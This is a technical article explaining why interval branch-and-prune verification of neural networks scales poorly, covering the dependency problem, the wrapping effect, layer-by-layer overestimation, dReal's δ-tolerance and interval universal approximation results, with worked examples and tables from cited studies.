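# Why interval branch-and-prune scales poorly on neural networks: the dependency problem and input dimension

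## How interval search checks a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in some region. Interval branch-and-prune, a verification method from numerical analysis and constraint solving, computes a guaranteed range for the output over a whole region of inputs. If that range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the method splits the region in two and repeats the computation on each half. It works with almost any activation function, and its proofs remain valid despite rounding error. However, it becomes much slower on larger networks, because it treats neurons that share the same inputs as independent when computing bounds, and because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

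### Networks, boxes and interval bounds

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into an output through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Two activation functions matter here. The ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, maps every number into the range between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Neither function decreases as $z$ grows or has a slope above 1.

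A box is a product of intervals, one for each input. The typical question is whether the output $f(x)$ stays below a threshold $t$ for every $x$ in a given box. The margin at $x$ is the distance by which the true output satisfies the property, which here is $t - f(x)$. Most other properties reduce to the same form. For instance, to show that a classifier always scores class A above class B, one adds a final layer that subtracts one score from the other. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the property can generally be treated as part of the network.

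Bounding such a network over a box takes only three rules of interval arithmetic:

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\; b+d]$$

$$w \cdot [a,b] = [wa, wb] \ \text{ if } w \ge 0, \qquad [wb, wa] \ \text{ if } w < 0$$

$$\sigma([a,b]) = [\sigma(a), \sigma(b)] \ \text{ for a non-decreasing } \sigma$$

The natural interval extension of a formula replaces every operation in it with its interval version. Applied to a network layer by layer, this is called interval bound propagation (IBP) in the verification literature. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations, since each neuron needs one sum for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. The resulting interval contains every value that the network takes on the box, but it may be much wider than the true range. How much wider depends on how the formula is written, which is why van Emden and Moa, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval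 Analysis*, insist on distinguishing expressions from the functions they compute.

### The branch-and-prune loop

The solver looks for a violation, meaning a point in the box where $f(x) \ge t$, and tries to show that there is none. It keeps a list of boxes still to examine, which at the start holds only the original box, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and bound the output over it.
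2. If the upper bound is below $t$, no violation is possible in the box, so discard it.
3. Otherwise shrink the box, cutting away parts that cannot contain a violation.
4. If something remains and it is still wider than a preset width $\varepsilon$, bisect it and put both halves on the list.
5. If the remaining box is narrower than $\varepsilon$ in every direction, stop and report it as a possible violation.

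When the list runs empty, the property holds.

The third step needs a contractor, a procedure that shrinks a box without removing any solution of the constraints. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives a small example with the constraint $x - y^2 = 0$, where $x$ is in $[1,2]$ and $y$ is in $[0,4]$. If $y$ were in the upper half $[2,4]$, then $x - y^2$ would be in $[1,2] - [4,16] = [-15,-2]$. That interval doesn't contain zero, so the contractor can remove the upper half.

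The forward-backward contractor gets the same kind of reduction more directly. It first evaluates the formula with intervals, from the variables to the final result, and stores the interval at each operation. Then it imposes the constraint on the result and works back to the variables, inverting one operation at a time. In the example, $y^2$ must equal $x$ and so lie in $[1,2]$, which restricts $y$ to the interval from 1 to about 1.414. For tanh, the backward step uses the ordinary inverse function. For a ReLU whose output must lie in $[c,d]$, the input must also lie in $[c,d]$ if $c$ is positive, but if $c$ is zero, the backward step shows only that the input is at most $d$.

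Goualard and Granvilliers proved in *Directional Consistency for Continuous Numerical Constraints* that if each variable occurs only once in the constraint, one sweep up and one sweep down achieve all that this kind of propagation can. A network with several hidden neurons almost never meets that condition, because each input feeds many of them. According to *Contractors*, in the documentation of the open-source interval computation library IBEX, contraction gets less accurate the more often variables occur.

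### A run by hand

Take a network with one input and two hidden tanh neurons, one receiving $2x$ and the other $x$, and let the output be the first minus the second:

$$f(x) = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$$

The property to prove is that $f(x) < 0.4$ for every $x$ in $[0,1]$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 0.3003 near $x = 0.53$, then falls to 0.202 at $x = 1$, so the property is true with a margin of at least 0.0997. The solver has to establish this from interval bounds. On a box $[a,b]$, the interval rules give the upper bound $\tanh(2b) - \tanh(a)$, which combines the first neuron's value at $b$ with the second neuron's value at $a$.

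Here is the search with bisection alone, leaving out the contractor for the moment:

| Box | Upper bound on the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.964 | bisect |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.762 | bisect |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.502 | bisect |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.462 | bisect |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.517 | bisect |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.443 | bisect |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.329 | discard |
| [0, 0.125] | 0.245 | discard |
| [0.125, 0.25] | 0.338 | discard |
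| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.390 | discard |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.403 | bisect |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.386 | discard |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 0.351 | discard |
| [0.375, 0.4375] | 0.346 | discard |
| [0.4375, 0.5] | 0.350 | discard |

The search takes fifteen evaluations in total, and the eight discarded boxes cover all of $[0,1]$, so the property holds. One box of width 0.25 is enough at the right-hand end, where the first neuron has nearly levelled off, but the stretch just below 0.5 needs boxes of width 0.0625.

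With the contractor on, the same problem needs no bisection. A violation requires $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x) \ge 0.4$. On $[0,1]$ the second neuron's value is at least 0, so the first must be at least 0.4, which means $x \ge 0.212$. The first neuron's value is at most 0.964, so the second can be at most 0.564, which means $x \le 0.639$. This shrinks the box to $[0.212, 0.639]$. A second pair of sweeps shrinks it to $[0.353, 0.492]$. The third gives $x \ge 0.475$ and $x \le 0.371$. No number satisfies both, so the solver discards the whole box.

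This success depends heavily on the example being small. If we replace each hidden neuron with two identical copies and halve the outgoing weights, the network computes the same function and has the same interval bounds, but the contractor removes nothing from $[0,1]$. To find a lower bound for one copy of the first neuron, it must allow the other copy its full value of 0.964, and half of that already exceeds the required 0.4. The contractor fails to trim the upper end of the box for a similar reason, so the search has to go back to bisection.

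### Why the answer can be trusted, and when the loop ends

A procedure is sound if it never proves a false property. Branch-and-prune is sound because no step discards a violation. The interval bound contains every true output value, so a box whose bound stays below the threshold contains no violation. Contraction removes only points that are not violations, and bisection removes no points. If the list of boxes becomes empty, the input region contains no violation. On a computer, the interval operations must also round lower ends down and upper ends up, so that rounding can only widen an interval.

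Gao and colleagues require the shrinking step to meet three conditions. It must never enlarge a box, it must never remove a solution, and interval evaluation must be unable to rule out a solution in any nonempty box it returns. They also show what goes wrong without each condition. If shrinking may enlarge boxes, the loop can run forever. If it may remove solutions, it could empty every box and "prove" that any problem has no solution. Their counterexample for the third condition is the equation $x^2 + 1 = 0$ on $[-1,1]$. An operator that shrinks the box to the single point 1 satisfies the first two conditions, but the solver would then report a near-solution at that point, where the left-hand side equals 2.

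A particular program may implement this algorithm incorrectly, so *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) describes how an interval solver can produce complete formal proofs of its results.

The search finishes when the margin is positive everywhere, because interval bounds converge to the true range as boxes shrink. In the example, an input interval of width $w$ gives the two hidden neurons inputs of width $2w$ and $w$. Tanh never widens an interval, and the subtraction adds the widths, so the output interval is at most $3w$ wide. The upper bound therefore exceeds the true output by at most $3w$ anywhere in the box. With a margin of at least 0.0997, every box narrower than about 0.033 is pruned, so 32 equal boxes are certain to suffice, though the run above used only eight.

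The same argument works for any network of ReLU and tanh neurons. A box of width $w$ has an output interval no wider than $Cw$, where the constant $C$ can be computed from the absolute values of the weights. If the margin is at least $m$ everywhere, the solver discards every box narrower than $m/C$. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) contains a convergence proof of this kind for networks that are Lipschitz continuous (their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input). *Interval Analysis*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has a machine-checked version for general functions, which also requires that a smaller box never gives a wider bound.

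The search also disproves a false property, as long as some input violates it by a positive amount. Bisection eventually produces a box around such an input that is small enough for even the lower bound to exceed the threshold.

Interval search may never finish when the smallest margin is exactly zero. Boetius and colleagues describe interval bounds with input bisection as a complete method, meaning one that finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, but this seems slightly too strong. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[0,1]$, and the property to check is that the output is at least zero. The output is zero everywhere, so the property holds. But the lower bound on every box $[a,b]$ is $a - b$, which is negative however small the box, so in exact arithmetic the bisection never ends.

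### dReal and the tolerance δ

A practical solver handles the zero-margin case by accepting a small error. dReal is an open-source branch-and-prune solver, built on IBEX, for formulas over the real numbers that may contain functions such as sine, exponential and tanh. Given a formula that describes a violation, it returns either "unsat", meaning no violation exists, or "δ-sat", meaning one exists if each constraint is relaxed by a tolerance δ (0.001 by default). With "δ-sat", it also returns a small box that contains the near-violation.

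Only "unsat" is definite. If the threshold in the example is tightened to 0.301, the output never reaches it. But with a tolerance of 0.001, the relaxed question is whether the output ever reaches 0.300, and it does near $x = 0.53$. Gao and colleagues' definition therefore allows the solver to return either answer. After a "δ-sat" result, the user should run the network on a point from the returned box before reporting a counterexample. The stopping width $\varepsilon$ must be small enough that the interval bound, and not only the function, varies by less than δ over the final box. For a network with constant $C$, any $\varepsilon$ below $\delta/C$ is small enough.

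Without the tolerance, verifying tanh networks may be undecidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that an algorithm for exact verification of networks with tanh and similar activations exists if and only if there is one for deciding all statements about real arithmetic with the exponential function. Whether there is one is an open problem. Gao and colleagues proved that the δ-relaxed question is decidable on any bounded box for every function that a computer can evaluate to arbitrary precision.

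That generality drew people to dReal for networks. *Generate and Verify* (2020), which verifies perception systems, uses dReal because it can represent convolutions, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softmax and batch normalisation, but names scalability as the main obstacle to wider use of verification tools. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of choosing which variable dReal should bisect. By default, dReal bisects the variable with the widest interval. The paper states that dReal's method is exponential in the number of dimensions.

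The running time is the number of boxes multiplied by the work on each. Janardhanan and Sen (2026) organise their worst-case analysis of interval methods in much this way, with explicit terms for the volume of the starting box, the target tolerance and the work required for each interval evaluation. A single evaluation of a neural network takes little work, so long running times must come from the number of boxes. That number depends on how loose the interval bound is on a box of a given width, and on how many boxes of the necessary width it takes to fill the input region.

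## Why interval bounds widen from layer to layer

Interval bounds become loose when a formula contains the same variable more than once. The expression $x - x$ equals zero for every $x$, but for $x$ in $[0,1]$ the interval rules give $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$. The upper bound would require the first $x$ to be 1 while the second is 0. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent and so overestimates the range, which is called the dependency problem. In a neural network every input occurs many times, and the overestimation usually grows with each layer.

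### Repeated variables

Ramon Moore, who developed interval analysis in the 1960s, proved that the natural interval extension gives the exact range when each variable occurs only once. Walster lists the conditions in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*: the expression must be rational, never divide by zero, involve only finite real numbers, and use each interval variable at most once. The range is exact because when two parts of a formula share no variable, every value of one can occur with every value of the other. Combining their intervals therefore adds no impossible cases, so every intermediate interval is exact, and so is the final result. The same argument works for continuous functions such as tanh and ReLU.

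Some formulas can be rewritten to meet the condition. Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, gives the example $x^2 - x$ on $[0,1]$. The interval rules return $[-1,1]$, which is eight times as wide as the true range $[-0.25, 0]$. Completing the square gives $(x - 0.5)^2 - 0.25$, where $x$ occurs once and the interval result is exact. But *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* concerns a case where no rewriting helps.

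A network can be far from satisfying the single-occurrence condition. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, an input feeds all 50 neurons of the first layer, each of those feeds all 50 neurons of the second, and so on, so the input reaches an output along $50^6$ paths, about $1.6 \cdot 10^{10}$. If the output were written as a single formula in the inputs, each input would occur once per path. IBP produces the same interval as evaluating this formula with every occurrence treated as independent, although it never writes the formula out.

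Repeating a variable makes the interval too wide only when its occurrences move the result in opposite directions and should partly cancel. In $x + x$, both occurrences move the result in the same direction, so for $x$ in $[0,1]$ the computed interval $[0,2]$ is exact.

### The layer formula

For a network whose ReLUs are all active, we can calculate the loss of precision exactly. We describe a box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, a vector of half-widths with one entry per input. A neuron that computes $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$ has an interval with centre $\sum_j w_j c_j + b$ and radius $\sum_j |w_j| r_j$, because each input can take whichever endpoint moves the sum further from its centre. For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$, the new radius is $|W| r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. The biases shift only the centre.

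Suppose that every ReLU receives an interval of positive numbers only. It then passes the interval on unchanged, and after $L$ layers the radius is

$$r_{\text{interval}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\, r$$

The true range is narrower. With every ReLU active, the network is a single linear function with the matrix $W_L \cdots W_1$. In that form each input occurs only once in each output, so the exact radius is

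$$r_{\text{true}} = |W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\, r$$

The two formulas differ only in whether one takes absolute values before or after multiplying the matrices. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove both formulas and call the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius the tightness of the bound. A tightness of 1 means the interval is exact, and 0.01 means it is a hundred times too wide.

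Each entry of $W_L \cdots W_1$ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output, where a path's contribution is the product of the weights along it. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the network, but the interval calculation adds to the width for every path. The interval is exact only if, for each input and output, all nonzero path contributions have the same sign.

Halving every input's range halves both radii, so their ratio stays the same. Bisection therefore reduces the absolute overestimation but not the overestimation relative to the true range. The constant $C$ in the convergence argument above also comes from the product of absolute weights. The sum of a row of $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$ is the greatest factor by which IBP can widen a box whose inputs all have the same width.

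### Layers that undo each other

The gap can grow exponentially even when the true range doesn't grow at all. Take two inputs and give every layer the same weight matrix:

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix rotates and reflects the plane without changing any distance. Applying it twice returns every point to where it started, so $W^2$ is the identity. But the entries in each row of $|W|$ sum to $\sqrt{2}$, so IBP multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{2}$ at every layer.

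Let both inputs have the range $2 \pm 0.001$, and choose the biases so that the centre of the box is again $(2,2)$ after each layer. The radii then develop as follows:

| Layers | True radius | Interval radius | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | none |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 32-fold |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.024 | 1024-fold |

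After 20 layers the output equals the input, but the interval for the output runs from 0.976 to 3.024. Up to this point all the intervals are positive, so the ReLUs cause none of the widening. At layer 22, the interval radius reaches 2.048 and the interval includes negative numbers. From there on, IBP treats the ReLUs as possibly inactive, although their true inputs never drop below 1.998.

The overestimation can be much larger in wider layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) analyses layers whose matrices are random orthogonal maps, meaning random rotations and reflections in $n$ dimensions. Each layer multiplies the interval radius by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. The true radius grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are, because a composition of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal. The bounds after $k$ layers are therefore too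 wide by a factor of about $(\sqrt{2n/\pi})^{k-1}$. With 50 neurons per layer, each layer after the first multiplies the overestimation by about 5.6, so the bounds are about 5,700 times too wide after six layers.

Mao and colleagues find a similar pattern for weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, as is common when initialising a network. If a sum has $d$ terms with random signs, its typical size grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the sum of the absolute values grows like $d$. For two linear layers with $d$ neurons between them, the expected tightness therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 500$ it is about 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. Each further pair of equally wide layers multiplies the tightness by this factor or a smaller one, so tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Making all the initial weights smaller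 doesn't improve the tightness, because it shrinks the true range and the interval by the same factor.

### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

Krukowski and colleagues attribute the loss to the wrapping effect, a term from the study of differential equations. Numerical analysts who compute guaranteed bounds on a moving system track a set of possible states from one time step to the next. If they enclose the set in an axis-aligned box after each step, and the motion rotates or skews the set, every new box includes states that the system can't reach. The next step carries these states forward along with the reachable ones.

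Csendes, by contrast, attributes the loss in a network to the dependency problem. For layer-by-layer propagation, the two explanations describe the same loss. The first two layers of the example above show this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the deviations of the inputs from their centre, in units of 0.001, so that both lie in $[-1,1]$. The neurons of the first layer compute

$$y_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad y_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$$

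and the first neuron of the second layer computes $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which equals $x_1$.

Substituting the formulas for $y_1$ and $y_2$ shows the dependency problem. The result is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_1 - x_2)$, in which both inputs occur twice. Interval arithmetic doesn't cancel $x_2$ against $-x_2$, so all four terms contribute to the width and the computed interval is $[-2,2]$ instead of $[-1,1]$.

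The wrapping effect is visible in the set of possible pairs $(y_1, y_2)$, which is the input square rotated by 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box around this set has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the square's. One corner of that box is $y_1 = y_2 = \sqrt{2}$, which would require $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, a point outside the input square. The second layer maps this impossible corner to 2, so the interval is again $[-2,2]$.

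The two effects can differ in other settings. A formula such as $x^2 - x$ may cause a dependency error within one time step of a simulation, before the new set is enclosed in a box. A single network layer has no such error, because each neuron's weighted sum contains each value from the previous layer only once, so its interval is exact for the layer's input box. All the loss comes from passing a box from one layer to the next, which discards information about which combinations of values can occur together.

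### What the activation functions change

The formula for $r_{\text{interval}}$ assumes that every ReLU is active. When a ReLU receives an interval $[l,u]$ with $l \ge 0$, the interval passes through unchanged. If $u \le 0$, the output is exactly zero, and every path through that neuron disappears along with the overestimation it contributed. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable and its output interval is $[0,u]$. None of these cases widens the interval, so the product of absolute weights remains an upper bound on the interval radius.

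Unstable neurons add two further problems. First, overestimation in earlier layers can make a neuron look unstable when it isn't. If a neuron's true inputs lie in $[-2,-1]$, its output is always zero. But if IBP has widened that interval to $[-5,2]$, the output interval becomes $[0,2]$, and the bounds on later layers include the effects of outputs that never occur. Second, a network with truly unstable neurons is no longer a single linear function on the box, so multiplying the weight matrices no longer gives the true range. Mao and colleagues describe computing the exact range of a ReLU network as intractable.

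For small boxes, however, the linear calculation is still a good approximation. Mao and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network (a network that applies the same weights at many positions in an image) trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They calculated the network's true tightness with an exact solver. For input radii up to 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their linear estimate was off by less than 0.5% on average. At a radius of 0.1, the error was 2.2%.

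Tanh affects the width differently because its output always stays between −1 and 1. If an interval lies entirely on a flat part of the curve, tanh makes it much narrower. For example, $[3,4]$ becomes an interval only 0.004 wide. But if overestimation has stretched an interval across both flat parts, tanh returns nearly all of $[-1,1]$. If a neuron's true inputs lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$ but IBP gives $[-9, 11]$, the true outputs lie between 0.716 and 0.801, while the output interval is $[-1,1]$ to several decimal places.

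This saturation stops the exponential growth but leaves useless bounds. If every neuron in a layer has the interval $[-1,1]$, the bounds on later layers no longer depend on the input box. Bisection may also have little effect at first. In the example, halving the interval's radius from 10 to 5 gives $[-4,6]$, and the output interval still covers more than 99.9% of $[-1,1]$. The lower end of the output rises substantially, to −0.245, only after two more halvings, which give $[-0.25, 2.25]$.

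Krukowski and colleagues observed the same kind of saturation in classifiers that end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Even for moderately small input boxes, IBP often produced output intervals of width 1, which means only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

### Why separate variables for the neurons do not help

A constraint solver can also give every neuron its own variable and add one constraint for each neuron's weighted sum and activation, instead of representing the network as one long formula in the inputs. Each variable then occurs only once in each constraint, as Goualard and Granvilliers's result requires, but the dependency problem remains.

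The repetition is now spread across constraints, because the variable for a neuron occurs in a separate constraint for every neuron it feeds. A contractor works on one constraint at a time, and contractors exchange information only through the intervals of the variables they share. Separate intervals for $y_1$ and $y_2$ can show that each is at most $\sqrt{2}$, but not that they never reach $\sqrt{2}$ together.

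In the rotation network, this quickly becomes a problem. We again measure all values as deviations from the centre, so the inputs lie in $[-1,1]$. After an even number of layers, the first output equals the first input, so it is at most 1. Suppose the solver must rule out a first output of 1.5 or more.

With two layers, the contractors can rule out a violation. The first output is $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so a violation requires $y_1 + y_2 \ge 2.12$. Neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ can exceed 1.41, so both must be at least 0.71. For $y_1$ this means $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and since neither input exceeds 1, neither can be negative. For $y_2$ it means $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, which leaves only the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. The output there is 1, so the solver can discard the box.

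With four layers, the contractors remove nothing from the input box. The steps are:

1. The intervals of the third-layer neurons have radius 2.83. A violation requires the two values to add up to at least 2.12, so each must be at least −0.71. This removes part of their intervals.
2. The second-layer neurons have the intervals $[-2,2]$. For the first third-layer neuron to be at least −0.71, the two second-layer values must add up to at least −1. One of them can be as high as 2, so the other need only be at least −3, which it already is.
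3. The constraint for the second third-layer neuron requires the difference of the same two values to be at least −1. This doesn't narrow their intervals either.

The second layer's bounds have not changed, so the bounds on the first layer and the inputs cannot change either, and repeating the sweeps makes no difference. The property is true with a margin of 0.5, but the solver has to bisect the input box to prove it.

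Practical solvers therefore need to search as well as propagate. JET, a recent solver for graphics processors described in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, combines interval arithmetic, constraint propagation and search. To recover the lost information without bisecting, a solver has to combine several constraints, for example by expressing neurons as linear functions of the inputs.

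### How large the overestimation is in practice

IBP can fail to verify a true property of even a very small network. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each in $[-1,1]$, where the network always chooses the first of two classes. The second score minus the first never exceeds −0.3, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 for that difference, which doesn't rule out the second class winning.

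Csendes tries to bound the overestimation for networks in general. For $n$ layers of $m$ neurons, weights no larger than $W$ in absolute value and input intervals whose widths add up to $S$, he states that the overestimation is at most

$$2^{n/2}\, m^{n/2}\, W^n S$$

He concludes that small weights and few layers limit the problem. That conclusion is sound, but his formula gives too low a bound for deep, wide networks. Take one input in $[0,1]$ and four layers of six neurons, counting the output layer as Csendes does in his own example. Let all the weights be 1, except that each output neuron adds three of the values it receives and subtracts the other three. The third-layer neurons all have the interval $[0,36]$, so each output interval is $[-108,108]$. The true output is always zero, so the overestimation is 216, but Csendes's formula allows at most 144. His proof adds up $m$ intervals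 from the preceding layers but omits the resulting factor of $m$ from the total.

Each input reaches an output neuron along $m^{n-1}$ paths, and each path contributes at most $W^n$ times the input's width, so the overestimation is at most $m^{n-1} W^n S$. In the example this is exactly 216.

Csendes also says that networks with a single hidden layer don't have the dependency problem. This can be true only if the hidden neurons are the outputs. His own example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, has a single hidden layer, and its interval bounds are too wide on every box, as the zero-margin case above showed.

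The same paper reports a test on MNIST with a network that has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It gives the number of test cases in which at least one ReLU received an interval containing zero:

| Width of the input intervals | Cases with such a ReLU |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,178 |
| 0.01 | 2,389 |
| 0.001 | 310 |
| 0.0001 | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 4 |

Judging by the numbers, the cases are probably the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. If so, more than nine in ten had an unstable neuron at a width of 0.1. These figures show how small a box must be before the whole network behaves like a single linear function. They don't measure overestimation directly, because the intervals that enter the first hidden layer are exact, so an unstable neuron there is truly unstable.

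*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares plain intervals with symbolic propagation on six deeper ReLU networks from a public collection. Symbolic propagation carries linear functions through the network instead of intervals. The table gives the average output widths for input intervals of width 0.02. "Robust" means that training included deliberately misleading inputs within the stated distance.

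| Layers × neurons | Training | Plain intervals | Symbolic propagation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | regular | 4.70 | 0.62 | 8 |
| 3 × 100 | regular | 9.62 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 4 × 1024 | regular | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | about 900 |
| 6 × 500 | regular | 35.15 | 0.08 | about 440 |
| 6 × 500 | robust (0.1) | 96.23 | 0.02 | about 4,800 |
| 6 × 500 | robust (0.3) | 29.60 | 0.01 | about 3,000 |

The symbolic bounds also contain the true range, so apart from rounding, plain intervals are too wide by at least the ratio in the last column. The last two ratios are rough because the symbolic widths have only one significant digit. The networks differ in several respects, so the table doesn't show the effect of depth separately from that of width, but the two small networks clearly have the lowest ratios. For comparison, six random orthogonal layers of 500 neurons would give an overestimation factor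 of about 1.8 million. Trained weights aren't random, and inactive ReLUs remove many paths, which probably explains much of the difference.

When Szász and Bánhelyi made the input intervals five times wider, the plain interval output of most of the networks also became about five times wider, as the linear formula predicts. For the regularly trained 6 × 500 network, the output became nine times wider, probably because the wider input intervals made inactive neurons unstable, so more paths contributed to the width.

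Krukowski and colleagues made a similar comparison with affine arithmetic, which represents each neuron as a linear function of shared variables and adds a new variable for the error at each unstable ReLU. They tested three sizes of convolutional network on MNIST, and the smallest also on two sets of colour images. They also tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on 64-pixel digit images. As a reference, they ran each network on 1,000 random points from the input box and recorded the spread of the outputs.

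For the medium and large networks on MNIST, the widths from affine arithmetic were close to the sampled spread, while those from IBP were far larger. The sampled spread cannot exceed the true range, and it is usually narrower because random points rarely come near the corners of a box with hundreds of dimensions. The affine widths may therefore be even closer to the true range than to the sampled spread. The gap between IBP and the other methods was smaller for networks trained with IBP, and shrank further as the boxes used in training grew.

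Mao and colleagues measured tightness for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After training against misleading inputs, but without interval bounds, the network had a tightness of 0.001 when training allowed each pixel to change by 2/255, and 0.007 when it allowed 8/255. The interval bounds were about 1,000 and 140 times too wide. These values are for infinitely small boxes, so the size of the test boxes can't explain them. For the network trained with 2/255, an input box has to be about 1,000 times narrower before its interval output is as narrow as the original box's true output.

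## Whether a network can be made easy for intervals

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different interval bounds. One example is the function that equals 1 up to $x = 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and then stays at 0. The formula $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ computes it, but on $[0,2]$ the interval rules give $[-1,2]$. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ also computes it, and its interval is exact on every box because $x$ occurs only once. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) makes the same point with two ReLU networks for this function, whose bounds on $[0,1]$ are $[0, 1.5]$ and $[0,1]$.

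### Networks with almost exact bounds

The universal approximation theorem, a classical result from 1989, states that neural networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Baader and colleagues proved a version for interval bounds. For every such function $f$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval $N^\#(B)$ satisfies

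$$[l+\delta,\; u-\delta] \subseteq N^\#(B) \subseteq [l-\delta,\; u+\delta]$$

for every box $B$ in the region, where $[l,u]$ is the true range of $f$ on $B$. The same network works for all boxes, large and small.

The proof constructs the network as follows:

1. Cut the range of $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ between neighbouring grid points.
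3. For each slice, find the grid rectangles on which $f$ lies above the slice. For each of these, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
4. Add up the bumps for each slice, cap the sum at 1, and multiply it by $\delta/2$. The sum over all slices, plus the minimum of $f$, approximates $f$.

If $f$ lies well above a slice throughout a box, a single bump covers the whole box and has the exact interval $[1,1]$. The other bumps can only add to this, and the cap removes the excess. If $f$ lies well below the slice, all the slice's bumps are exactly 0. Errors can come only from slices close to $l$ or $u$, at most two at each end, so the error at each end is at most $\delta$.

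The rectangles must include combinations of many grid cells. If each bump covered only one cell, a box that straddled two cells would give both bumps the interval $[0,1]$, and IBP could not prove that one of them is always active. Including these combinations makes the network very large. Suppose each input lies in $[0,1]$, $f$ never changes by more than the largest change in any input, and $\delta = 0.2$. The grid spacing is then 0.1, which gives 55 possible intervals per input and $55^m$ rectangles for $m$ inputs. With five inputs, each slice may need up to about 500 million bumps.

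*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions. Multiplying the input of a tanh by a large number makes its curve close to a step, and the difference of two shifted steps marks out an interval. The construction also uses fewer ReLUs per bump, $4m+2$ instead of $10m-3$, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

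There is also no efficient general way to convert an existing network into one with tight interval bounds, unless P = NP. One IBP pass over the converted network would approximate the range of the original, and Wang and colleagues proved that approximating this range is NP-hard.

### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network, however large, is "completely provable" on the points −2, 0 and 2 with the labels −1, 1 and −1. The network classifies by the sign of its output, and it is completely provable on these points if, for every radius below 1, one IBP pass over the whole box of that radius around each point gives an interval with only the correct sign. The boxes don't overlap, because neighbouring points are 2 apart.

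The function $1 - |x|$ classifies all these boxes correctly. A network can compute it as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, each ReLU has range $[0,\varepsilon]$, so IBP gives $[1-2\varepsilon, 1]$, while the true range is $[1-\varepsilon, 1]$. The IBP lower bound reaches zero at a radius of 0.5, although the function stays positive up to a radius of 1.

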